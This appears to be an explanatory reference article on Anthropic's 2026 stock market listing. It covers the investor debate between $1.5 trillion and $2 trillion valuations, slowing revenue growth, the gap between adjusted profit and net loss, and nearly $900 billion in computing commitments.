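# Investor doubts and official calls for delay before Anthropic's stock market listing, October 2026

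## Anthropic's path to a stock market listing

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude models. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, after its initial public offering (IPO), or first sale of shares to the public. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) describes the offering as the biggest ever. Most investors had expected a valuation of $2 trillion, but five weeks before trading began, some who had seen Anthropic's latest revenue figures had begun to discuss about $1.5 trillion. In the same week, Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller (its elected chief financial officer), asked the company to pause the offering until it had dealt with risks that it had itself described.

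Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. Siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive and president, led the group. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites several former employees who said the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and because it did not trust those leaders with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflict between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. It now has more than 5,000 staff.

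Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests alongside a stated public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for "the long-term benefit of humanity". Huamani (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* that few public benefit corporations trade on an exchange, and that those few are much smaller than Anthropic. There is little experience of how such a board behaves once the company's shares trade publicly.

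### Why a company that fears AI sells shares

The October filing has 93 pages of risk factors, which list what could harm the business and its shareholders. Huamani calls that length unusual. One of the risks is that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It is fair to ask why a company that believes this would want to grow, especially with the public's money.

Anthropic's answer, a spokesperson told Nolan, is that it wants a "race to the top" on safety. If one developer can build carefully and still make money, others have a reason to compete on safety too. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) includes part of a September 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei made a related argument. He wrote that refusing to build the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, that building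 it too fast would be reckless, and that Anthropic had looked for "a middle way". The race-to-the-top argument works only if Anthropic's models stay among the best, since rivals have no need to follow the example of a company with weak models.

To stay near the front of the field, Anthropic has committed to spend at least $518 billion over a decade on cloud services, computing and infrastructure, according to Vinn and Sen (2026), in *Exclusive-Investors temper Anthropic IPO valuation expectations over revenue growth slowdown, sources say*. Other totals differ depending on what they include. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, give $417 billion for future leases of computing and infrastructure, while the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts all computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

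Still, the company was not about to run out of money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still held $131 billion of it, with positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. The commitments explain why it would eventually want much more capital, but not obviously why it needed that capital in November. The timing matters because officials were asking it to wait.

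A listing also gives existing shareholders a way to sell. The cover page of Anthropic's filing provides for them to sell alongside the company, which receives nothing from those sales. NPR reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day.

In September Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising AI systems, said in a personal view that AI developers think what they are building might wipe out humanity, and that commercial pressure is one reason they press on, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Legal experts told NPR that a listing could increase that pressure, because delaying a risky model might now hurt the share price. Dario Amodei took the opposite view at the opening bell, saying that the sale left Anthropic financially stronger and that this strengthened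 its resolve to put safety first. Both effects could be real, because a company with more cash depends less on its next round of investors but also gains a large new group of owners who watch the share price.

### How a US offering works

A company must register a sale of shares to the US public with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, or qualify for an exemption before it can sell them. The usual registration document is Form S-1. Most of it is the prospectus, which sets out for investors the company's accounts, its risks and the terms of the offer.

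A company can start the process by submitting a confidential draft to SEC staff, who will review it if the company promises to publish its filing at least 15 days before any road show, the series of presentations at which a company and its banks pitch the shares. The SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* sets this condition, and a later update kept it, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The staff check whether the disclosure is complete and clear. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* explains that they do not judge whether the shares are a good investment or whether the company should list. An official who thinks a company is too dangerous to list therefore cannot expect this review to decide that question.

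During the review, the company may gauge interest from large investors. Anthropic did so at its investor day on 14 October, when Amodei and finance chief Krishna Rao met prospective IPO investors at its San Francisco headquarters. The company next publishes a prospectus that leaves the price and number of shares blank, then amends it to add a price range.

The underwriters, the investment banks that manage and sell the offering, then collect orders, strictly called "indications of interest", which record how many shares each client would like and at what price. The banks use the resulting order book to recommend a final price, but the company decides. A higher price raises more money for the company and usually earns the banks a larger fee, but the banks also want their clients to see the shares rise after buying them. The sale can go through once the SEC has declared the registration effective.

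Trading then begins on the exchange, where buyers and sellers set a price that can differ a good deal from the offering price. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that Anthropic's first trade was 34% above the offering price. Such swings occur partly because founders, staff and early backers often agree not to sell for a period, typically 180 days, which leaves few shares available at first.

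The investor day came early in this sequence. The SEC had a confidential draft, but there was not yet a public prospectus, a price range or an order book. Three people told Vinn and Sen, on condition of anonymity, that some of those attending had discussed the $1.5 trillion figure. No investor had promised to buy at that value, and Anthropic had not offered to sell at it. They could not yet have made a deal, because no offer to buy could be accepted before the registration took effect. Anthropic (2026) stated this rule when it announced its public filing on 26 October, and it had still not determined the price range or the number of shares.

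An investor who talked of $1.5 trillion in October was therefore free to order at $2 trillion in November, or to stay away. The talk still had some value, because many of the people in the room were likely buyers and the banks would have to find a price range they could accept. The October figure is better read as an early sign of demand than as a forecast of the price.

### Valuation, annualized revenue and adjusted profit

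Suppose a software firm has 100 million shares, each selling for $20. Its valuation is $2 billion. If it also owes its staff 10 million shares that it has not yet issued, its fully diluted valuation, which includes those shares, is $2.2 billion. Both figures are correct at the same share price, so it helps to check which one a headline uses.

The firm took in $50 million last quarter, so its annualized revenue, or run-rate revenue, is four times that, $200 million. This is what it would take in over a year if every quarter matched the last one, though it has never taken in that much in a year. The figure overstates the coming year's revenue if sales are about to fall and understates it if they are growing fast. Investors often divide a firm's valuation by its run-rate revenue, which here gives ten.

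Over the same quarter the firm had costs of $60 million, so it lost $10 million. But $15 million of those costs were shares that it gave to employees. If it leaves them out, it can report an adjusted profit of $5 million. "Adjusted" means that the company has chosen to exclude something, so it is useful to check what was excluded.

The size of Anthropic's loss depends heavily on the measure used. For 2025, Vinn and Sen give revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, an operating loss of more than $8 billion and an overall loss of $42 billion. Most of the difference between the two losses came from changes in the book value of liabilities from earlier fundraising. Mowshowitz explains a later loss of about $80 billion in the same way. Anthropic had issued notes whose value moved with that of its shares. As the company became more valuable, its accounts showed a larger debt to the noteholders, and the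 increase counted as a loss although no cash had left the company. Investors can ignore that item without being misled, but they might be misled if they ignore the operating loss as well.

### Funding and the dispute with Washington

Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between February and May 2026. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February, according to Quartz (2026). On 28 May, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which includes the new money. The investment firms Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the round. About $15 billion of the total came from earlier commitments by large cloud companies, including $5 billion from Amazon. Anthropic said it would spend the money on safety research, computing power and its products.

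Annualized revenue had passed $47 billion that month, so the price the investors negotiated privately valued the company at a little over twenty times that figure. In a stock market listing, a much larger group of buyers would judge the price, including some with no earlier stake to protect.

Four days later, on 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a confidential draft of its Form S-1. The company described this as an "option to go public" that depended on market conditions, and gave no price. Fiegerman (2026) noted in *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion* that the filing put Anthropic in a position to list before OpenAI. OpenAI filed its own preliminary papers later in June, but Altman said in September that it had delayed its plans, so investors would have to value Anthropic without a market price for its closest rival.

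The option soon looked less secure. In June the US government imposed export controls, which restrict foreign access to a technology, on Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most powerful models. The White House feared users could get around the model's guardrails, the measures meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks. Anthropic had dismissed those concerns, Semafor reported, and after the controls were imposed it sent staff to Washington to negotiate. A group of AI experts argued on Anthropic's behalf that Fable was "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

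That defence was awkward for a company about to sell shares. Anthropic had built its reputation on being more careful than its rivals, and its supporters were now arguing that its model was no more dangerous than theirs. It is also hard to sell shares at a valuation close to $1 trillion while a key product is off the market. The controls don't seem to have kept Fable away from customers into the autumn, since Mowshowitz, writing in late October, discusses it as a current product. But prospective shareholders had seen that one government decision could interrupt the business.

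In June, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, set the record that Anthropic would have to beat. Its IPO raised $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, gives SpaceX's valuation at the time as $1.75 trillion. The record is for money raised, so a lower valuation would not put it out of Anthropic's reach, but existing owners would have to give up more of the company to reach it. Raising $75 billion requires selling 3.75% of a company valued at $2 trillion, or 5% of one valued at $1.5 trillion.

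### Dates, October to November 2026

- 14 October: Anthropic's investor day in San Francisco
- 15 October: Reuters report on investors' lower valuation
- Same week: Levine's letter to Anthropic
- 26 October: public filing of the prospectus
- 10 November: press coverage of the price range
- 18 November: final offering price
- 19 November: first trade on Nasdaq

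## The financial case for valuing Anthropic at about $2 trillion

### Who put forward the figure

Anthropic had not set its own valuation by October, and the $2 trillion figure came mainly from existing investors. In August, six of them told the Financial Times that they expected the company to list at that value, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026). Later that month, *Anthropic could raise $100bn, ten times Europe's largest listing in decades* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that backers were modelling at least $2 trillion and that the company said it had set no target. By mid-September, people trading on the IPO in advance had also raised their estimate above $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic’s value for IPO reaches around $2tn due to the AI boom* (Kitson, 2026).

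Some later coverage described this expectation as the company's own goal. For example, Wilkins (2026) calls it Anthropic's "target" in *Investors Disturbed by Anthropic's Financial Data*. Bloomberg reported talks at a valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Valuation Reports Range From $1.5 Trillion to $2 Trillion* (2026) points out that these were not announced terms either. The banks may have suggested similar numbers in private, but the earliest reports attribute the expectation to investors.

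Backers know the company better than most outsiders do and also gain from a high price, but their reasoning is easy to check. In May investors had paid a little over twenty times Anthropic's annualized revenue. By August investors expected that revenue to reach $100 billion to $120 billion by the end of 2026, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is heading toward the largest IPO ever* (2026). Twenty times $100 billion is $2 trillion. The backers' case therefore required Anthropic to roughly double its revenue between May and December, and stock market investors to pay about the same multiple as private investors had.

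### Revenue growth

At the investor day on 14 October, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from $11.6 billion in the second quarter, and that it had made a profit on an adjusted basis, Vinn and Sen reported. Third-quarter revenue was more than three and a half times the total for all of 2025, which was nearly $4.6 billion, or twelve times the 2024 figure.

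Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, gave a slightly higher third-quarter figure of $16.956 billion. Most of the quarterly figures below come from *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. The fourth-quarter figure for 2025 is the full-year total minus the total for the first nine months.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter |
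|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2025 | $1.4 billion | – |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | $2.0 billion | 48% |
| First quarter 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% |
| Second quarter 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| Third quarter 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

The drop in growth from 144% to 47% disappointed some investors. But Anthropic had also grown at almost 47% at the end of 2025, and growth then nearly tripled. An optimist can reasonably say that Anthropic's sales come in bursts, perhaps following its model releases, and that one slower quarter is weak evidence of a lasting change. However, another such jump is harder from a much larger base. Anthropic also added less revenue in the third quarter ($5.4 billion) than in the second ($6.8 billion), so the slowdown is not just an effect of measuring growth in percentages.

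There were also reasons to think that the slowdown might pass. Mowshowitz blamed it on a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals', as users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was a strong competitor. He also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the summer. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, and noted that Anthropic's value on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, had fallen by only about 4% on the third-quarter news. The investor Gavin Baker of Atreides Management argued that growth had already accelerated in October, according to *Investerare prutar på Anthropic* (Colliander, 2026).

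Sacra's estimates make it a little harder to share others' optimism about October. They show annualized revenue rising 23% in about three months, from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October. Anthropic would need to grow another 25% in two months to reach $100 billion, which was only the low end of what investors had expected. That is possible for a company that started the year at $9 billion, but it requires the acceleration that Baker described.

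The customer figures are probably the best evidence that demand is real. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the twelve months to the end of September, up from 950 a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). About 250 of them spent more than $10 million each, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

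Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%. This means that its customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much as they had then, even with those who left counted as spending nothing.

Anthropic had also become less dependent on a few customers. In 2025, two customers supplied nearly a quarter of revenue. In the first nine months of 2026, the five largest together supplied that share, and none exceeded 10%. Many of the largest customers still have no long-term contract, and Sacra calculates that 79% of revenue comes from usage, which customers can cut at any time. Being able to change their usage freely also let customers increase it, which is how revenue rose so quickly in the spring.

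### Whether the business makes money

Growth would be worth little if each new sale cost more to serve than it brought in. Anthropic spent more on computing than it earned in revenue for most of its history. In the last quarter of 2025 it took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure. By the second quarter of 2026 it took in $2.08, Tully reports. Backers could point to that change as proof that revenue was growing faster than computing costs.

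The ratio then slipped to $1.72 in the third quarter. Anthropic had run short of capacity and spent $5.0 billion, about half of its computing bill for the quarter, on short-term contracts that it says cost "significantly more" than its multi-year deals. If the same capacity had cost a fifth less, for example, the company would have saved $1 billion and made an operating profit of about $400 million instead of a $567 million loss. On an optimistic reading, Anthropic had more demand than it had planned for and can fix the problem by signing longer contracts, provided demand is still there when the cheaper capacity arrives.

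Cash flow also looked healthy, with operations bringing in $6.6 billion over the first nine months of 2026 after using $2 billion in the same period of 2025. In July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) described the emergence of a "clear winner" in selling AI models profitably and credited Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Whether Anthropic made the third-quarter profit of over $1 billion given in the title depends on which measure of profit is used.

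### From operating loss to net loss in 2025

In 2025, Anthropic took in nearly $4.6 billion and spent $12.65 billion on running the business, leaving an operating loss of $8.06 billion. The operating loss in 2024 was $2.98 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *We must pay Google the difference*. Wang (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs*, reports that computing and infrastructure accounted for $7.33 billion of the 2025 spending, three times as much as in 2024.

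The accounts then subtract about $34 billion because earlier financing that investors could exchange for shares had become more valuable. That brings the net loss to about $42 billion.

A small example shows why a rising share price creates a loss. Suppose an investor lends a company $1,000 in return for a note that the investor can swap for 100 shares. At $10 a share, the note is worth $1,000. If the shares rise to $25, the note is worth $2,500. The company then records a $1,500 loss because what it owes is worth $1,500 more, even though it has paid out no cash. When the investor swaps the note for shares, the debt disappears.

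Existing shareholders do bear a cost, because they own a smaller fraction of the company. But a fully diluted valuation that includes the 100 new shares already accounts for that cost, so an investor who also marks the company down for the accounting loss counts it twice. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's notes as effectively converted already. If so, charges of this kind should largely end once the shares are issued.

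The same charge accounts for most of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) attributes $72.4 billion of the loss to the notes. The operating loss was only $693 million, which leaves about $7.6 billion of other non-operating items, so treating the whole loss as a revaluation of the notes is a slight exaggeration.

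### A profitable quarter with a $23 billion loss

Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15% in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). On revenue of $17 billion, that is an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion. This figure excludes the shares Anthropic gives to staff and its non-cash charitable contributions, which included $2.0 billion that quarter to match employees' donations. The remaining gap of about $1.1 billion between the adjusted profit and the operating loss should be mostly staff shares.

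| Third quarter of 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Adjusted operating profit | about $2.5 billion |
| Shares given to staff | about –$1.1 billion |
| Donation matching | –$2.0 billion |
| **Operating loss** | **–$0.6 billion** |
| Rise in the value of notes and similar financing | –$21.9 billion |
| Other items | –$0.8 billion |
| **Net loss** | **–$23.3 billion** |

All three results cover the same three months. The $23.3 billion loss is of little use for judging whether selling access to Claude is profitable. The adjusted profit is a better guide, but it leaves out part of the cost of paying staff, which most employers cannot avoid. If Anthropic stopped giving its staff shares, it would presumably have to pay them more cash or lose some of them to rivals.

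The donations are more debatable, because Anthropic could reduce them without harming its product and such a large charge may not recur every quarter. Counting staff shares as a cost but leaving out the donations gives a profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue. That seems a fairer measure of the business than the adjusted profit or the operating loss, but it is still small for a company that might be worth $2 trillion. Fortune (2026) calculated in August that such a valuation would normally require yearly profits of $59 billion to $79 billion, so nearly all of the value has to come from future growth.

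### Which figures auditors had checked

US rules require a prospectus to include audited annual accounts, which cover Anthropic's 2025 revenue, operating loss and $42 billion net loss. The 2026 accounts are unaudited, as Rijo notes, and so are the figures Anthropic gave at the investor day. Customer counts, revenue retention and adjusted profit are the company's own measures and are not part of the audited accounts.

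The case for $2 trillion is slightly awkward because the quarters in which Anthropic began to make money are all unaudited. In the audited year, it spent almost three dollars for every dollar it earned. Still, the company is legally liable if unaudited figures in its prospectus are materially wrong, and the October revenue figure rose by only about 1% in the November filing. The adjusted margin for the third quarter changed more, from 11% according to Mowshowitz, citing Bloomberg, to 15% in the filing. The change was in Anthropic's favour, but its size is a good reason not to rely too heavily on an early adjusted figure.

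Some critics accused Anthropic of hiding its third-quarter results because the public filing of 26 October covered only the period through June. Mowshowitz thinks the company could not have prepared accounts to the required standard within 26 days of the quarter's end. The figures appeared a week later, and investors had already heard the main ones, which supports that explanation.

### What Anthropic would do with the money

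Tully expected the IPO to raise about $100 billion and take Anthropic's reserves well above $200 billion. Most of that money would go to computing power to train new models and run them for customers. The company already held enough to cover the $69.8 billion of spending commitments that Sacra lists for the twelve months after September, so the new capital would matter more for later spending.

Anthropic has mostly rented computing power from companies that buy the chips and equip the data centres. It now plans to buy some of the chips itself and install them in dedicated centres that other companies operate. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects this infrastructure, which it calls Anthropic Direct, to replace the expensive short-term capacity that hurt its third-quarter results.

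The change will make the cash figures look worse for a time. Anthropic spent $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets in the first half of 2026, which left it with about $3.45 billion of free cash flow, the cash remaining after such purchases. Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of the cost of a data centre, Tully says, so a company that starts to buy them cannot expect its capital spending to stay that low. Baker's point about positive free cash flow was correct in October, when Anthropic was still renting nearly everything.

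A much larger reason to spend is the prediction in Anthropic's prospectus, reported by Wang, that AI will change the world's economy more deeply than industrialization, electricity or the internet did. The company writes of helping to "bring forth an age of miracles". If the prediction is even roughly right, a few hundred billion dollars is a modest amount to spend on computing, and today's revenue is a poor guide to what the company could earn.

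A technology can change the world without enriching the companies that build it. Many railway and telecoms investors lost money on networks that turned out to be very useful. To justify a $2 trillion valuation, Anthropic has to keep a large share of the gains from AI, even though rivals sell similar models.

In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic plans to "close the loop", which means using its AI to build better AI. A company that did this first might improve faster than its competitors and stay ahead of them. Mowshowitz calls closing the loop the core of the business plan and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. The plan therefore supports a very high valuation but also makes that valuation fragile, because it depends on Anthropic succeeding.

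### Google and Amazon as investors and suppliers

Google and Amazon have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. They also supply much of its computing power, sell Claude to their cloud customers and build competing AI models. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan.

Anthropic's backers see these ties as an advantage. A business that already buys its computing from Amazon can add Claude without taking on a new supplier, and Anthropic gets access to scarce chips from companies that profit if it succeeds. Anthropic also states in its prospectus that "strategic business partners" are the main holders of its Class N shares, which carry no votes in most matters.

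Google and Amazon also sell to Anthropic. The September draft of the prospectus listed spending commitments of $111.1 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, Dina reports, and by November the Google figure had risen to about $121.3 billion. If Anthropic spends less with Google than it promised, it must pay the difference. Part of what the two companies invest in Anthropic can therefore come back to them as sales, so their investment is weaker evidence of its value than the same sum from an ordinary fund.

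Companies that own Anthropic shares can report gains as its valuation rises. Amazon's accounts for the second quarter of 2026 include a gain of about $50.5 billion on its Anthropic shares, following Anthropic's funding rounds, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. That gain is not independent evidence of what Anthropic is worth, because Amazon based it on the price that investors had just paid.

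The May price depended less on these ties than it might seem. About $50 billion of that round came from investors other than the large cloud companies. They had no computing contracts of that size to gain from and still accepted a valuation of $965 billion, though they had not yet seen a quarter in which growth slowed.

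## Why some investors wanted a lower price

At a meeting on 14 October, Anthropic showed prospective shareholders results for a quarter in which its growth had slowed. The next day Vinn and Sen reported for Reuters, citing four people familiar with the matter, that some current and prospective investors were weighing a lower valuation. Three of the four said some investors at the meeting had discussed a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, well below the roughly $2 trillion investors had previously expected.

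### What the October reports can show

All four people spoke anonymously because they were not authorized to speak publicly. Their agreement makes it likely that such conversations took place, but it does not show how many investors took part or how much money those investors managed. The four may also have heard the figure from one another.

A fund that plans to buy shares gains if the banks believe demand is weak at $2 trillion. An existing shareholder would normally want the opposite, so doubts from current investors are more credible, unless those investors also planned to buy more. Vinn and Sen do not give the roles of the four people, but they report that most people at the meeting were among Anthropic's most prominent investors.

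The technology news site The Information covered the same meeting in *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation*. According to the article's opening summary, some attendees expected Anthropic would have to keep its valuation target "in check". The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn gives an account of the article that is fuller and more negative than the summary. In that account, some prospective investors thought the underwriters should lower their expectations, possibly to less than $1.5 trillion. Wallstreetcn also attributes the $2 trillion figure to private discussions at some of the banks, while Reuters attributes it to investors.

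About $1.5 trillion is still the better-supported figure, since three people gave it to Reuters. It remained in use on 3 November, when the Fortune article *Anthropic's third quarter results mean IPO math and history are not on its side* (Shao, 2026) cited reports that institutional investors were pressing for the lower end of a $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion range.

However, the $1.5 trillion figure was older than the meeting. On 1 October, a Wallstreetcn headline contrasted Silicon Valley's $2 trillion with Wall Street's $1.5 trillion. The third-quarter results therefore cannot have produced the lower figure. More likely, they strengthened the case of investors who already had doubts, and perhaps persuaded a few others.

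### Slower growth

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from more than 140% in the second quarter, when demand for Claude Code surged, to 45% in the third. How much this should lower the price depends on why growth slowed. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, gives three reasons: OpenAI won market share, Anthropic ran short of computing capacity, and some businesses moved to cheaper open-source models.

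A capacity shortage ends when more capacity arrives, so it is a reason to wait rather than to pay less. But customers who leave for cheaper models may not come back, and Anthropic might have to cut prices to keep the others. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, which is good evidence of a shortage. Wallstreetcn, however, also describes OpenAI as competing on price for business customers, with new models from Google and Meta adding to the pressure. Both explanations are probably true, and investors could not tell from the October figures how much each one mattered.

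Some of the revenue was also likely to disappear. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of it came from distillation, in which other companies use a model's outputs to train their own. That would be $840 million to $1.2 billion of third-quarter revenue. The company expected this income to fall in the fourth quarter. A cautious investor might also value it less than other sales, because each sale helps a possible competitor.

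Jeffrey Favuzza, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, thought Wall Street probably expected annualized revenue of at least $80 billion and hoped for more than $105 billion by the end of the year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue annualizes to $67.2 billion, but a quarterly average understates a growing company's revenue in the latest month. If revenue rose steadily at the reported pace, September alone would annualize to about $76 billion, still below Favuzza's lower figure.

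Anthropic's adjusted operating margin looked less alarming on closer inspection. Wallstreetcn describes the 11% that Anthropic gave investors in October as a year-to-date figure. The November filing gave 15% for the third quarter alone. The year-to-date figure was lower probably because Anthropic lost money in the first quarter, so the third-quarter margin had probably not changed between October and November. Shao reports that it had still fallen from 19% in the second quarter.

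The Information's *Did Anthropic Miss Its Peak IPO Moment?* suggested that the company had waited too long to list. In August, it could have sold shares on the basis of its second-quarter figures and might well have got a higher price, but the buyers would then have owned the shares when the slower quarter arrived.

### Falling technology shares and borrowed money

The investor day also came during a selloff in technology shares, which Vinn and Sen say hurt chipmakers, builders of AI infrastructure and "neoclouds", companies that rent out computing power for AI. The shares and bonds of CoreWeave, a neocloud, fell sharply on 15 October. South Korean memory-chip shares also dropped, according to Wallstreetcn, while investors worried about inflation and about interest rates staying high. SB Energy, which operates data centres, had postponed its IPO in September, and Holtec Nuclear had withdrawn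 its own.

A fund can admire Anthropic and still offer less for it, because it can now buy other AI companies more cheaply. Higher interest rates also reduce what distant profits are worth today. If Anthropic were to earn $100 billion ten years from now, an investor who wants a return of 10% a year would pay about $38.6 billion for that profit today, while one who wants 11% would pay $35.2 billion, or about 9% less. Nearly all of Anthropic's value lies in future profits, so its price is unusually sensitive to interest rates.

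Investors also worried about borrowing by the companies that build most of the data centres Anthropic rents, although Anthropic itself held far more cash than it needed that year. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) explains that these companies can raise the money because Anthropic has promised to pay them. If lenders become nervous, the builders may have to charge more for new capacity or deliver it late.

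Anthropic might also have to borrow one day. Damodaran gives its credit rating as BB+, one step below investment grade. Tony Trzcinka, a bond portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, told Shao that the company's existing obligations would probably keep it from borrowing at the low rates investment-grade companies get.

Anthropic's price and the prices of other AI shares could affect each other. According to Vinn and Sen, investors thought the near-term prospects of the AI market depended largely on the success of Anthropic's share sale. A low price could therefore push down other AI shares, which would make Anthropic look expensive by comparison.

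### Spending commitments of nearly $900 billion

Published totals for Anthropic's spending commitments rose from at least $518 billion in September to about $900 billion in November. The October prospectus left the overall total blank, as Rijo points out, so journalists calculated their own. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted $475 billion for cloud services and up to $750 billion including leases of computing chips.

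| Document | Commitments | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|
| Draft prospectus, September | at least $518 billion | Six partners, about ten years |
| Prospectus, 26 October | $475 billion to $750 billion | Herrera and Kahn's totals, without and with chip leases |
| First amendment, 2 November | $895.4 billion | Purchases and leases, to 2045 |
| Further amendment, 10 November | $900.9 billion | Purchases and leases, to 2045 |

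The September and November totals cover different periods, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026), so the difference of almost $400 billion does not show how much Anthropic took on in those two months. The November total also includes contracts that Anthropic signed after 30 September. Some of the increase was new, since the minimum owed to Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the first two public filings. The last row of the table comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), which puts the payments due in the first twelve months at $70.7 billion, up from $69.8 billion eight days earlier.

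#### When the money is due

Anthropic expects $447.5 billion of the $895.4 billion, about half, to come due before the end of 2030. Subtracting the $69.8 billion due in the first year leaves about $378 billion for the next three and a quarter years, or $116 billion a year. That is 1.7 times the revenue Anthropic would take in over a year at its third-quarter pace.

In the third quarter, computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 58 cents for every dollar of revenue. For the $116 billion in commitments to be the same share, revenue would have to reach about $200 billion a year. That is close to a forecast on which the valuation depended, according to Euronext's *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast*. Anthropic has in effect signed contracts that suit a company of that size. If revenue reaches only half the forecast, the commitments alone would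 exceed it.

Investors who doubted Anthropic in October were worried about 2028 to 2030, when its payments grow and its present cash may be gone. They did not need to believe that it would run out of money in 2027. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, counts $146.7 billion of cash, short-term investments and unused credit, which is 2.1 times what falls due in the first year.

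#### Whether Anthropic can cancel

Sean also sets out the terms of the three big cloud contracts. Together they make up $276.2 billion, or 31% of the total.

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays any shortfall and can cancel only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
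| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel after a breach by Microsoft, or drop capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |

The exit terms for Amazon and Microsoft protect Anthropic if its supplier fails, but not if its own customers lose interest. The minimums also leave out part of the expected bill. Anthropic expects to use another $125 billion to $150 billion of computing on Google's chips between 2028 and 2031, which is not included in its table of obligations.

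Much of the rest consists of leases. By 30 June Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub. Some of its power agreements run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, so the company could still be paying for electricity at a site after retiring three or four generations of chips there. This is not a problem if it still needs the site, and a long contract may even be an advantage if power becomes scarcer than chips.

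Anthropic's customers, who mostly pay for what they use, have made far smaller promises in return. Herrera and Kahn report that at the end of June they had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year deals with a fixed minimum, which makes its income safer but lowers its prices.

Anthropic says in its prospectus that it must increase revenue rapidly to meet its commitments, and also that "we expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time". Revenue could grow more slowly each year and still grow fast enough, but the two statements together imply less room for error than a valuation of $2 trillion would suggest.

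### The price as a multiple of revenue

Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, expected investors to price Anthropic rather than value it. He uses "valuing" to mean estimating the cash a company will produce, and "pricing" to mean finding out what others pay for something similar, often with a simple measure such as annualized revenue.

Third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion annualizes to $67.2 billion. A $2 trillion valuation is about 30 times that figure, and a $1.5 trillion valuation is about 22 times.

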